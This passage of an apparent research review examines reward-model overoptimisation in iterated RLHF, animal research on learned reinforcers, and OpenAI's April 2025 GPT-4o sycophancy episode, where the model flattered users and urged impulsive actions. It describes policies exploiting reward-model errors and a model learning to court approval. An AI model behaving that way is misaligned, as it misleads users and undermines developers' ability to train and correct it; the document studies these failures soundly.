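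Updating the proxy can prevent the decline. At the start of the example, putting a little of the limited resource into revenue or engagement adds much more value than putting it into diversity or well-being, so the proxy rewards the right attributes. Once all four attributes reach 5, a little more of any of them adds the same value, and beyond that point diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits, add more. A designer who checks at that point can stop the system or change the proxy.

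The proof that repeated updates keep improving outcomes assumes that each new proxy covers the attributes currently worth most at the margin. It also assumes that the machine lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for one in the proxy, and that it changes the world only slowly between updates. If the machine could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and in the worst case the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

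Updating the proxy also guarantees only improvement, not the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach the best outcome in their model by combining updates with a machine that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged during each step. In their model, this combination works better than either measure alone.

These conditions are demanding because the person must know the state of every attribute, including those the proxy omits. Retraining a reward model can supply that knowledge only if labellers can see the omitted quality in the outputs they compare. Labellers can see that an answer is padded, but they can't see a community's well-being decline over a year by comparing two rankings of posts, so a reward model fitted to the new comparisons would still omit well-being.

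### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well iterated RLHF works over four rounds, each with new comparisons, reward-model retraining and policy training. They varied which comparisons they kept, how they used earlier reward models and where each round's policy started.

Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers and supplied the gold reward. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the researchers trained the new reward model on the gold model's choices between the paired answers. They then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning and measured the results on 2,000 unseen instructions. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

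The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so a policy at a KL of 200 lost just 0.02 from its average score. This made the experiment a severe test, since almost nothing limited how far the policy could drift. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL.

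The gold reward at a given KL improved from round to round, which early stopping against the first reward model could not have achieved. Preventing the first-round collapse would not justify retraining by itself, because a developer could have avoided it by stopping early. The gains in gold reward flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Keeping every past comparison worked better than using only the newest ones or sampling a fixed total from all rounds, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Ensuring that the sample covered every prompt made little difference.

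Keeping the comparisons from every round also gave the final reward model four times as much data, and Gao and colleagues had found that more data reduces overoptimisation. But fresh comparisons seem to matter too. When Wolf and colleagues used only the newest 1,000 comparisons in each round, the policy held up much better in the fourth round than in the first. A run with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's outputs would show how much of the remaining advantage came from the amount of data.

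The improvement from retraining may be larger than a commercial developer would see. The first-round reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did little better than chance with that few. A developer who starts with hundreds of thousands of comparisons has a better first reward model, so retraining has less to fix.

Reusing old data worked better than reusing old reward models, at least with the smaller models. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their parameters, did about as well as using the newest one alone. With 160-million-parameter models, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as keeping all the data by the fourth round. Keeping all the data makes reward-model training longer each round, while scoring with several reward models adds computation to every step of policy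 training.

Wolf and colleagues also put the reward model's scores and the gold rewards on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the distributions diverged again at high KL, even where the averages looked close. This measure can miss errors, because swapping the reward model's scores for the best and worst outputs would leave the distribution unchanged.

### Policies that don't recover

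Comparing runs with different starting policies helps separate damage to the reward model from damage to the policy. When each round started from the original policy and comparisons were sampled from all rounds, results improved steadily. When each round continued from the previous policy, with the same sampling rule, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though each round used a newly trained reward model.

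Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become less varied. Even a perfect reward model has little effect on a policy that has almost stopped producing good answers, because there is rarely a good answer to reward.

A KL penalty also doesn't pull the policy back toward the original model if each round uses the previous policy as its reference. The penalty in this experiment was too weak to matter either way, but a developer using a stronger one would have to consider which version of the model to use as the reference.

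A compromise is to start each round from the average of the previous round's initial and final policy parameters. Results with this method improved steadily on average and were better with the larger reward model, but it did not recover the most badly overoptimised runs. Restarting from the original policy remained the most reliable choice, although each round then discards what the last policy learned and has to make all the improvement again.

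Retraining can make a reward model more accurate without removing the behaviour the policy learned from the earlier version. Developers should therefore keep a copy of the policy from before it began exploiting the reward model.

### How correct labels can entrench an error

Retraining might also fail to correct the reward model itself, because the new training data come from the current policy, which produces what the old reward model scored highly. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this loop can preserve the reward model's errors even when every label is correct.

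This invented example follows their simplest model. People value each unit of accuracy at 1 and each unit of padding at 0, but the reward model scores them at 1 and 0.5. Each additional unit of either is harder to add, so the policy adds them in proportion to the reward per unit. It writes an answer with 2 units of accuracy and 1 of padding. The reward model scores the answer at 2.5, but its true value is 2.

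Retraining on this answer correctly lowers its score. But the answer contained twice as much accuracy as padding, so retraining reduces the accuracy weight by twice as much as the padding weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.9 and 0.45. Their ratio is still two to one, so the next answer contains accuracy and padding in the same ratio, and retraining on it again leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged.

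The weights settle at 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for padding. The policy then writes answers with 1.6 units of accuracy and 0.8 of padding, which the reward model scores at 1.6. That equals their true value, so the prediction error on these answers is zero and learning stops. The reward model still rewards a unit of padding half as much as a unit of accuracy.

As in the chocolate example, the learner can't separate two features that always occur together. Adding one old answer with 2 units of accuracy and no padding would separate them. The reward model would score that answer at 1.6 instead of its true value of 2, and the correction would raise only the weight on accuracy. Checking the reward model only on current outputs would not reveal the error, which is another reason to include outputs from earlier policies.

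Gauthier and colleagues prove a version of this for a reward model that multiplies each feature by a weight. They assume that the policy finds its best response at every step and that the reward model learns only from the latest output. Under these assumptions, the weight vector grows or shrinks but never changes direction, and the system settles on outputs worse than the best available. Wolf and colleagues note that a reward model can be stable, meaning that optimising against it and then retraining gives the same model back. Such a model can still be wrong, as the padding case illustrates.

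With a more complicated reward model, the errors may also move from one kind of output to another. The policy exploits a kind of output that the reward model overrates. Retraining corrects that score, but by then the policy has found another kind that the reward model has not learned to score properly. Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when this process fails to reach good behaviour.

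### Correcting for the policy's influence

Ordinary policy-gradient training treats the reward model as fixed during each update, so it ignores the effect of today's outputs on tomorrow's scores. Gauthier and colleagues work out what a policy would maximise if training took that effect into account. For an output y,

effective reward(y) = r(y) + g · I(y)

Here r(y) is the reward model's current score for y. I(y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when y gets slightly more weight in retraining, and g measures how the average score of the policy's outputs changes with those parameters. The product g · I(y) is therefore how much producing y raises or lowers the policy's future scores.

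Calculating exactly how retraining would change a large reward model would be impractical, so foresighted policy optimisation considers only how retraining on an output would change that output's own score. Retraining should lower the score of an output the reward model overrates, so the method subtracts something from that score now, and it adds something to the score of an underrated output. Suppose one answer has a score of 3 and a true value of 1, while another has a score and true value of 2.5. If the correction removes half of any error, the scores become 2 and 2.5, and the second answer now scores higher.

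The protection against overrated outputs comes as much from the simplification as from foresight. The exact formula rewards anything that raises future scores, whether or not those scores are deserved. If retraining on one output raised the scores of many overrated ones, the exact term could favour producing it. The simplified version counts only an output's effect on its own score, so it always penalises overrated outputs.

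The simplified correction needs the output's true value, which the developer lacks, so Gauthier and colleagues also offer a "lookahead" version that compares the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered an output's score relative to a reference answer, the method treats the output as overrated. Choosing outputs this way needs no extra labels, but retraining the reward model still requires labels.

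In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard iterated training approached the best behaviour and then drifted away from it. Training with the correction, using the true values, reached the best behaviour and stayed there. This held across five random seeds.

### The language-model test

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, as the policy and trained it for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, the training program chose one by its score, and the policy learned to imitate it. The reward model then learned from a comparison between the chosen answer and a reference answer. A second, frozen copy of the language model labeled the comparisons.

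They compared the trained models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers.

| Version compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

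The lookahead result is weak. Almost half the questions ended in ties, and counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 52.5%. The probability of getting at least this many wins by chance was about 3% in a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would double this to nearly 6%. Training also used only one random seed, so the result doesn't show how much the win rate varies between runs.

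The 63.2% result is much stronger statistically but harder to interpret. That version consulted the simulated labeller about all eight candidates at every step, while standard training used it only to label the chosen answer. Some of the advantage probably came from this extra information. Choosing answers by the labeller's preferences alone would have been an obvious control.

The labels are also a problem because the labeller preferred whichever answer was more predictable, word by word, under the frozen model. That model was a copy of the policy before training, so the correction favoured answers the original model was likely to write, much as a KL penalty does. The correction may have done better partly because it kept the policy close to where it started.

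The labels also did not directly reward truthfulness, which the final test measured. The judge was told to punish confident false statements, which could favour a model that declines to answer. When asked to complete the name of a Gulf state called "the United what?", the model trained with the labeller's preferences replied that it had no information, while the standard model correctly named the United Arab Emirates.

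Most importantly, the test compared the three trained models only with one another. It didn't include the original model or one trained against a frozen reward model, so it can't show that retraining made anything worse. The evidence that errors become entrenched comes from the proof and the small simulations. Gauthier and colleagues call the language-model work a proof of concept and acknowledge that their theory assumes a reward model with a single best fit, which neural networks generally don't have.

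### Why the results differ

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model helped, while Gauthier and colleagues warn that it can reinforce mistakes. Their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Gauthier and colleagues, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | All, a sample or none | Latest 1, 50 or 500 outputs, or all | Not reused |
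| Policy | Restarted, blended or continued | Continued | Continued |
| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters, retrained from the same base each round | Two layers of 32 units, or larger, updated continually | Only the final layer updated |
| Labels | 7-billion-parameter reward model | Exact true values | 1-billion-parameter language model |

The two groups largely agree on old data. In the small-network simulation, standard training came close to the best behaviour when the reward model kept learning from every past output. Increasing the number of stored recent outputs from one to 500 did not reliably help. Once a policy's behaviour has settled, its recent outputs resemble one another, so 500 of them may contain little more information than one.

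The reward model's size could also explain some of the contrast. When Gauthier and colleagues enlarged the network's layers from 32 units to 256, the collapse largely disappeared, without any correction to the policy's training. A small network that can't represent the true values everywhere has to give up accuracy in one region to gain it in another. In their language-model test, they trained only the reward model's last layer, which limited it in a similar way.

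Restarting the policy and the reward model may also matter. Wolf and colleagues got good results even with only the newest comparisons, as long as they reset the policy to its original version. They also retrained the reward model from the same base each round, so a mistake in its parameters could carry over to the next round only through the data. In the other two experiments, both the policy and the reward model continued without a restart.

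The small network's labels were exact, so their source is less likely to explain why it failed. But the source of labels does make the language-model results hard to compare. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict human preferences is a better stand-in for people than a measure of how predictable a text is to a small language model. Unlike people's labels, though, the larger model's labels aren't affected by fatigue, changes of mind or the policy's influence.

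A single experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could test all eight combinations of keeping or discarding old comparisons, restarting or continuing the policy, and using a small or large reward model. They should train on the same total number of comparisons whether or not they keep old ones, so that the effect of more data isn't mistaken for the effect of more varied data. They should also include a reward model that stays frozen after training on the same number of comparisons.

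If continuing to train the same policy does harm only when researchers discard old data, the likely cause is the loop that Gauthier and colleagues describe. If it does harm even with the full history, the policy itself is more likely to be damaged. Researchers could test this directly by using the reward model from a failed run to train a fresh copy of the original policy. If the new policy does well, retraining had repaired the reward model, but the repaired model could not fix the old policy.

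Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one graphics processor to train each run and another 18 to score it. With eight seeds for each of the eight combinations, the experiment would take about 3,400 processor-hours without the controls, which a university group could afford. Having people label every round would cost much more, since it would take 256,000 comparisons at 1,000 per round. People could instead judge a sample of the final outputs, which would at least show whether they agreed with the simulated labeller.

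### Renewal without new human labels

Because labels are expensive, some researchers have tried retraining the reward model without new ones. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) propose two ways to do this using the policy's own outputs. One trains the reward model to represent those outputs better, without judging which are good. The other generates artificial preferences between the outputs. Lang et al. report better results than earlier methods on three benchmark datasets.

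Learning to represent new outputs could help a reward model apply what people have already taught it. For example, it might learn to recognise a familiar kind of argument in an unfamiliar layout. But it can't learn from unlabelled text whether people like the layout.

Artificial preference labels mark one output as better than another, so their value depends on how that output is chosen. Suppose a reward model labelled new pairs by its own scores and then trained on those labels. Even where it gave one output only a 73% chance of being preferred, the label would always favour that output. Training would therefore widen the gap between the scores, making the model more confident without teaching it anything new about what people prefer.

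In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) optimise the policy against the current reward model, then generate answers to the same prompts with the versions of the policy from before and after this step. They label the newer version's answer as better and retrain the reward model on these pairs.

Their method includes two safeguards. During policy training, they keep the checkpoint whose answers the current reward model most often scores above the previous policy's, and they stop if no checkpoint improves enough. Before retraining the reward model, they discard pairs in which it scores the older answer much higher.

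The policy, an 8-billion-parameter chat model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, improved its win rate from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers and a formula adjusts for their length. Three rounds of DPO without updates to the reward model reached 47.2%. This is some evidence that updating the reward model helped, especially as Shi and colleagues trained the policy on only two-thirds of the prompts. However, they updated the reward model just once in the full run, so the result doesn't show what would happen over many rounds.

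Labelling the newer answer as better is reasonable while the policy is improving. But past the peak of an overoptimisation curve, newer answers score higher on the reward model and lower on the gold reward. Many pairs would then have the wrong label, and the reward model would learn to prefer the outputs that exploit it.

Neither safeguard would catch the policy exploiting the reward model's errors, because both rely on that reward model. The newer checkpoint would pass the reward model's check, and the filter would discard a pair only if the reward model scored the older answer much higher. The only other human judgement comes from the labels that trained the original reward model and whatever the policy learned from people before the process began. Both came before anyone had seen the new outputs, so they can't reveal a mistake about them.

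A small number of human comparisons could tie the artificial labels back to human judgment. After each policy update, people could compare a few hundred newer answers with older ones, without knowing which were newer. If they mostly preferred the newer answers, artificial labels that favor newer answers would be right more often than wrong, and the developer could use many thousands of them. If that preference had disappeared or reversed, the developer should stop making these labels and return to an earlier policy.

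## What experiments on animals and people show about learned reinforcers

If the extinction argument is right, a learned signal should lose its power to reinforce an animal's behaviour once the primary reward stops. Psychologists have tested this since the 1930s.

### Sounds that stand in for food

B. F. Skinner trained rats to come to a food tray when they heard the click of the machine that delivered pellets. He then gave them a lever that produced the click, and they pressed it even though no food came. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* traces the clicker training of dogs back to this work.

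In 1938 Bugelski tried the click on rats that already pressed a lever for food. When he stopped the food, rats that still heard the click pressed the lever more times before giving up than rats that heard nothing. This doesn't prove that the click was rewarding, because less had changed for the rats that still heard it, and they may have taken longer to notice that the food was gone. Skinner's test avoids this problem because his rats had never pressed the lever for food.

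A learned signal can lose its reinforcing effect within an hour. Rats tested for 60 minutes without a break had stopped pressing for the signal by the end. But rats tested in four 15-minute sessions were still pressing at a high rate at the end of the fourth, so rest may restore some of the effect.

To become a reinforcer, a signal has to predict the reward, not just occur near it. In 1950 Bersh paired a light with food pellets up to 120 times. More pairings made the light a stronger reinforcer, with diminishing returns, and the light worked best when it came on about a second before the pellet. Schoenfeld, Antonitis and Bersh turned on a light while rats were already eating, and after 100 pairings it had no measurable reinforcing power.

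Zimmerman got a much more durable effect by making the primary reward unreliable. Thirsty rats learned to respond to a buzzer to get water, and he gradually cut the water back until it followed only one buzz in ten. He then stopped the water and gave them a bar that sometimes sounded the buzzer when pressed. They pressed it often and persistently.

In a later version of his method, from 1959, pressing the bar let rats into a runway. Wike and Platt, in *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing* (1962), compared rats that got the buzzer and the runway with rats that got only the runway, and found no significant difference. Whether the primary reward had been constant or occasional also made no significant difference. The rats may have been pressing to get into the runway, in which case their persistence wasn't evidence that the buzzer stayed rewarding. This criticism doesn't apply to the original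 experiment, which had no runway.

A learned signal can also teach an animal something new if the animal still gets some food. Williams and Dunn had rats and pigeons learn which of two stimuli to choose, then repeatedly reversed the correct answer. They rewarded only some of the correct choices with food. When a food-paired stimulus followed the other correct choices, the animals made substantially fewer errors and needed fewer food rewards to learn than when those choices looked just like mistakes. The stimulus didn't help if it had never been paired with food.

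This resembles using a small number of human judgements to support a large number of reward-model scores. The experiment shows that a weak link to the primary signal can be enough to sustain a learned reinforcer, but because the food never stopped, it doesn't show that a reinforcer can last without any link.

A learned reinforcer may also be very specific. Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Elements of a compound elicit little conditioned reinforcement*, trained rats with a compound cue that included a sound. The rats later pressed a lever at a high rate to produce the whole compound, but they pressed hardly more for the sound alone than other rats did for a sound they had never heard. A rat's learned reinforcer can therefore lose nearly all its force without any extinction when part of it is missing.

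### Reinforcers or signposts

Psychologists disagree about how learned reinforcers affect behaviour. A click that has been paired with food might make an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done, as food itself is supposed to, or it might only signal where and when to expect food.

Delay-reduction theory, which the psychologist Edmund Fantino developed, values a signal by how much it shortens the expected wait for food. Suppose a pigeon pecks at two keys, and after 30 seconds on average one of them lights up. The left light means that food is 15 seconds away, and the right light means 45 seconds. If the two lights are equally common, the average wait from the start is 60 seconds. The left light cuts the wait by 45 seconds and the right light by 15, so the theory predicts that the pigeon's share of pecks on the left key will be

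45 / (45 + 15) = 75%

If the lights took 120 seconds to appear, the average wait would be 150 seconds. The reductions would be 135 and 105 seconds, and the predicted share would fall to 56%. The same light is worth less relative to the other when both come after a long wait.

On this theory, an extra signal that doesn't bring food closer has no value. The review *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007) supports this. Adding more supposed reinforcers to the last stage before food didn't make animals prefer the option that led to that stage, and if anything they preferred the other option.

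Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, came to the opposite conclusion. They kept the rate of food constant and varied how often each of two responses produced a food-related stimulus. Choices followed the rate of the stimulus. Delay-reduction theory has no term for this effect.

Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, also found an effect that waiting time can't explain. Pigeons worked through a three-stage sequence for food. In some phases, the second-stage stimulus reliably signaled whether food would come at the end. In those phases, the pigeons responded faster in the first stage, although the overall chance of food and the time it took were the same. Three of the four birds responded faster at the start of the sequence than at the end. The pigeons were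 evidently working for the reliable signal, which fits the view that a learned signal gets its power to reinforce from what it predicts.

People may be less responsive to such signals than pigeons. In *An evaluation of methods for studying the effects of conditioned reinforcement* (2023), Morris, Vollmer and Dallery adapted the 2006 experiment for human volunteers. Even in the group that responded most, choices followed the rate of the signals much less closely than in the original.

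Other experiments favour the signpost interpretation. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes one by Krägeloh and colleagues in which food for a response at one location meant that the next food would be somewhere else. The pigeons changed location, although they should have stayed if food had simply strengthened the response before it. Children did much the same in a similar study. Food-related lights have a comparable effect. After a peck produces one, pigeons favour whichever key the light usually signals will provide more food, even if it is not the key they just pecked. In a 2010 review, Shahan himself discussed learned reinforcers as signposts.

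Both interpretations imply that a signal will stop working once an animal learns that it predicts nothing, but they differ more in what they imply for AI. If a click is only a signpost, it affects behaviour differently from a reward model's score, which the training algorithm applies directly. In that case, the fact that clicks lose their effect would be poor evidence about reward models.

### Signals that outlast the value of their source

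Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that some learned signals become valuable in themselves. His main evidence is a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by giving it to the rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. When the rats were later given a lever that produced only the cue, they still worked to produce it.

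If the rats had wanted the cue only as a way to get sugar, they should have stopped pressing for it. The result is still consistent with the extinction formula, in which a cue loses value only when it appears without its reward, because making the sugar unpleasant didn't involve presenting the cue alone. The cue's value was out of date, like a reward model fitted to old labels. That value might not have lasted over hundreds of presses, since Rigoli reports that learned reinforcers do extinguish when they repeatedly appear without a primary reward.

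An animal can quickly correct an outdated value once it has the relevant experience. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. After a large meal, they pressed as often as hungry rats did, as long as no food arrived. When the lever produced food again, the full rats stopped within a few trials. They apparently had to eat the food while full to learn that they didn't want it.

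The same caution applies to second-order conditioning, in which an animal first learns that one stimulus predicts a reward or punishment and then that another stimulus predicts the first. In 1972 Rizley and Rescorla did this with rats and electric shocks. They then presented the first stimulus without a shock until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second stimulus. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* lists similar findings with rewards and with tastes. According to *Do rats learn conditional independence?*, Holland and Rescorla similarly found that devaluing food weakened responses to the first stimulus but not to the second.

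The second stimulus can keep its effect after the first has lost it. This is evidence against the strictest version of the view that a learned reward must stay linked to its source, because the animal doesn't update every learned value whenever the source changes. But extinguishing only the first stimulus gives the animal no experience of the second one failing.

The extinction formula implies that second-order signals should be short-lived if the pairings continue without the primary reward. Suppose a tone comes before a light that used to predict food. With each pairing, the tone's value moves a tenth of the way towards the light's, while the light's value falls by a tenth. If the light starts at 1 and the tone at 0, the tone's value peaks at about 0.39 after nine or ten pairings and falls to 0.14 after thirty.

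Timing affects what the animal learns. *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning* reports that the animal seems to connect the tone with its own response to the light when the tone comes first, and with the light itself when the two occur together. In the second case, extinguishing the response to the light should also weaken the response to the tone.

The order of training also matters. In sensory preconditioning, the tone and the light occur together before the light comes to predict food. Extinguishing the light then does weaken the response to the tone. *Preconditioned cues have no value* tested whether rats would press a lever for a stimulus trained in this way. They pressed no more often for it than for a control stimulus, though they did press for a stimulus that had come directly before food. An animal can therefore learn that a signal leads to food without the signal becoming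 a reinforcer, whereas an outdated reward model still reinforces behavior after it has stopped being accurate.

A learned reinforcer can be stronger for some animals than for others, even after the same training. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* reports tests on more than 1,500 rats after a lever's appearance had been paired with food. Some rats, called sign-trackers, mostly approached the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, went to where the food would arrive. Both groups then worked to make the lever appear even though no food came with it, but the sign-trackers worked harder.

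Some learned signals keep their value because what they predict keeps happening. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, rats could avoid shocks by pressing either of two levers, one of which also produced a safety signal. They preferred that lever, and still did in a test without shocks. Unlike a click that is no longer followed by food, a safety signal remains accurate when the shocks stop. It should lose value only as the animal stops expecting shocks.

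### Tokens and praise

Tokens resemble clicks, except that the animal has to exchange them for the reward. In 1936 Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put discs into a vending machine that gave them grapes. They then worked a lever to earn discs, and saved twenty or thirty of them when they couldn't spend them right away. They preferred blue discs, which were worth two grapes, to white ones, which were worth one. They preferred white discs to worthless brass ones, which they took only occasionally.

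The chimpanzees' preferences matched what the discs could buy, as the first view predicts. However, the brass discs were worthless from the start. A better test of lost value would let the chimpanzees get used to buying grapes with blue discs, then make the machine stop accepting those discs.

A decline in work could have several causes. *Token Reinforcement* (Hackenberg, 2009) reviews tokens as reinforcers, as cues for behaviour and as a way of organising it over time. In one experiment, pigeons responded less when they received tokens regardless of what they did, but they stopped only when there were no tokens at all. So animals may keep working in the presence of tokens for reasons other than earning more of them.

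Teachers also use tokens, which children earn for good behaviour and exchange for things they want. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports large average effects in classrooms, but only 18 of 96 published studies described the procedure completely enough to repeat it. The size of the effect is also weak evidence about durability, because the children can still exchange the tokens. Unlike pigeons, children can be told that the tokens are now worthless, and they may then stop collecting them without a single failed exchange. A learned reward can therefore lose its effect without extinction through repeated disappointment.

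Praise is harder to separate from the other rewards that come with it. Skinner thought that praise, money and good grades were especially strong because people receive them along with many different rewards. Rigoli finds only modest experimental support for this. Even if Skinner was right, praise might keep its effect in everyday life because it still often comes with help or company. It may also be rewarding by nature, since Byrnes proposes an innate drive for approval. To find out how long praise stays rewarding through learning alone, an experimenter would need people who didn't care about praise at first, and would then have to stop all the rewards that had taught them to value it.

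Rigoli also points out that people largely form their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and keep them as adults. He takes this as a hint that learned values can resist extinction. But family, friends and colleagues often reward the same values for decades, so the values' persistence doesn't show that they could last without reward.

### Slower extinction after occasional reward

Behaviour usually lasts longer after the reward ends if the reward was only occasional. Hilton (1967), in *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*, found the same pattern using shocks with rats that stopped pressing a bar when they heard or saw a warning. Once the shocks ended, rats that had been shocked after only some of the warnings kept reacting for longer than rats that had been shocked after every one. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development*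 describes this pattern in fear conditioning more generally.

The extinction formula predicts the opposite. A signal that was followed by food one time in ten starts extinction with a tenth of the value of a signal that was always followed by food. Both values then shrink at the same rate, so the signal that was rewarded less often should always be weaker.

The formula ignores how surprising it is to get nothing. For an animal that has always been fed, a single miss is a sign that something has changed. If food came one time in ten, a run of ten misses would occur by chance 35% of the time, and the probability would fall below 1% only after 44 misses in a row. When rewards have been rare, even a learner that predicts them very well may have good reason to keep going for some time. This weakens the claim that a more capable learner will always notice sooner that rewards have stopped, though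 it would still notice eventually.

### What returns after extinction

An extinguished response can come back without new training. It may return after time has passed (spontaneous recovery), after the animal receives the reward or shock by itself (reinstatement), or after a change of surroundings (renewal). According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, these effects are why researchers widely reject the standard learning formula's assumption that extinction simply reverses the original learning, leaving the animal as if it had never been trained.

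*Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* explains the usual test for renewal. An animal learns a response in one place, undergoes extinction in another and then returns to the first, where the response often reappears. Researchers have seen this in pigeons, rodents and people. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton concludes that extinction teaches an animal to inhibit the response in a particular context and leaves the original learning in place.

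*The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake* shows that how much a learned response returns after extinction depends on how the extinction was done. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose when they saw a light or heard a noise or a clicker. They pressed about six or seven times per stimulus, compared with less than once beforehand. After withholding sucrose for two days, the researchers presented one partly extinguished stimulus alone and another together with a third stimulus. A week later, the rats responded more to the stimulus that had been presented alone.

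Prediction error could explain why extinction can work better when two stimuli are presented together. Suppose each stimulus still has a value of 0.2. If one appears alone, the animal expects 0.2 and gets nothing, an error of −0.2. If two appear together, the animal expects 0.4, so the error is twice as large and the animal learns more from the missing reward. Prediction error can thus help explain how well extinction works, even though the simple formula wrongly implies that extinction erases the original learning.

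Recovery after extinction isn't inevitable, and some extinction may be more permanent. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice learned to fear a sound and underwent extinction a month later. One group first spent five minutes in an unfamiliar open space, then received a brief reminder of the sound before the main extinction session. These mice showed none of the three kinds of recovery. However, the main comparison had only nine or ten mice per group, and the lack of recovery doesn't prove that the memory was gone.

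These experiments partly support the view that trained behaviour can outlast its reward. Much of what the animal learned survives, although the behaviour itself may disappear for days or weeks. The experiments mostly measure responses to a stimulus, not its power to reinforce new behaviour. Rigoli considers it an open question whether an extinguished reinforcer regains that power in a new context. Rest may help, since the rats given four short sessions kept pressing, but the breaks might have slowed the original loss instead of reversing it.

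### Why language models need separate tests

Results in animals depend on the species, the individual and the order of training, and a language model differs from an animal more than animals differ from one another. In an animal, the same experience can lower a signal's value and change the behaviour it supports, whereas RLHF makes these changes separately, in the value function and the policy.

Renewal has a plausible counterpart in language models. A model trained to stop doing something in one kind of conversation might still do it in another, which would resemble a rat's response returning in its original cage. The resemblance wouldn't establish a common mechanism, because the new training might not have covered the second kind of conversation.

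The effect of occasional reward is even less certain to carry over. In the earlier example of a policy with two possible answers and a single adjustable parameter, constant and occasional reward could both produce the same probability of giving answer A, and therefore the same parameter value. With no other learned state, such as a value function, the policy would then respond identically to any later training, however often it had been rewarded. A large language model has billions of parameters and could reach the same behaviour with different parameter values, so its reward history might affect how it responds to later training.

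Researchers could test whether this holds for models by training some copies of a model with constant reward and others with occasional reward until they all behaved alike, then giving them all the same further training without that reward. If the copies trained with occasional reward kept the behaviour for longer, the model would share at least this feature of animal learning.

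## Whether an approval signal needs a primary signal beside it

An approval signal used alone will keep changing a language model's policy, unlike a click, which loses its effect on a rat once it no longer brings food. But the signal may push the policy in the wrong direction, because people sometimes like answers that a careful judge would mark down.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several rewards at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written guidelines, and liked by users. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

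OpenAI believes that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept this tendency in check. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal was. If it was a reward model trained on labellers' comparisons, it was also a learned reward, though based on more careful judgements than a click.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a model on live users, seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among their measures, so the test partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up clicks would do well on the test whether or not its answers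 were better.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night, to limit the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the clicks caused the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. OpenAI published no reward weights and no comparison with a version trained without the new reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also mentions clicks as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so how much influence they had may have mattered more than whether they were used.

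### How much weight the primary signal needs

Suppose a developer gives the primary signal a weight of w and approval a weight of 1 − w. An accurate answer scores 1 on the primary signal but only 0.4 on approval, because it tells the user something unwelcome. A flattering answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. Their combined scores are

accurate: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6w

flattering: w × 0.3 + (1 − w) × 0.9 = 0.9 − 0.6w

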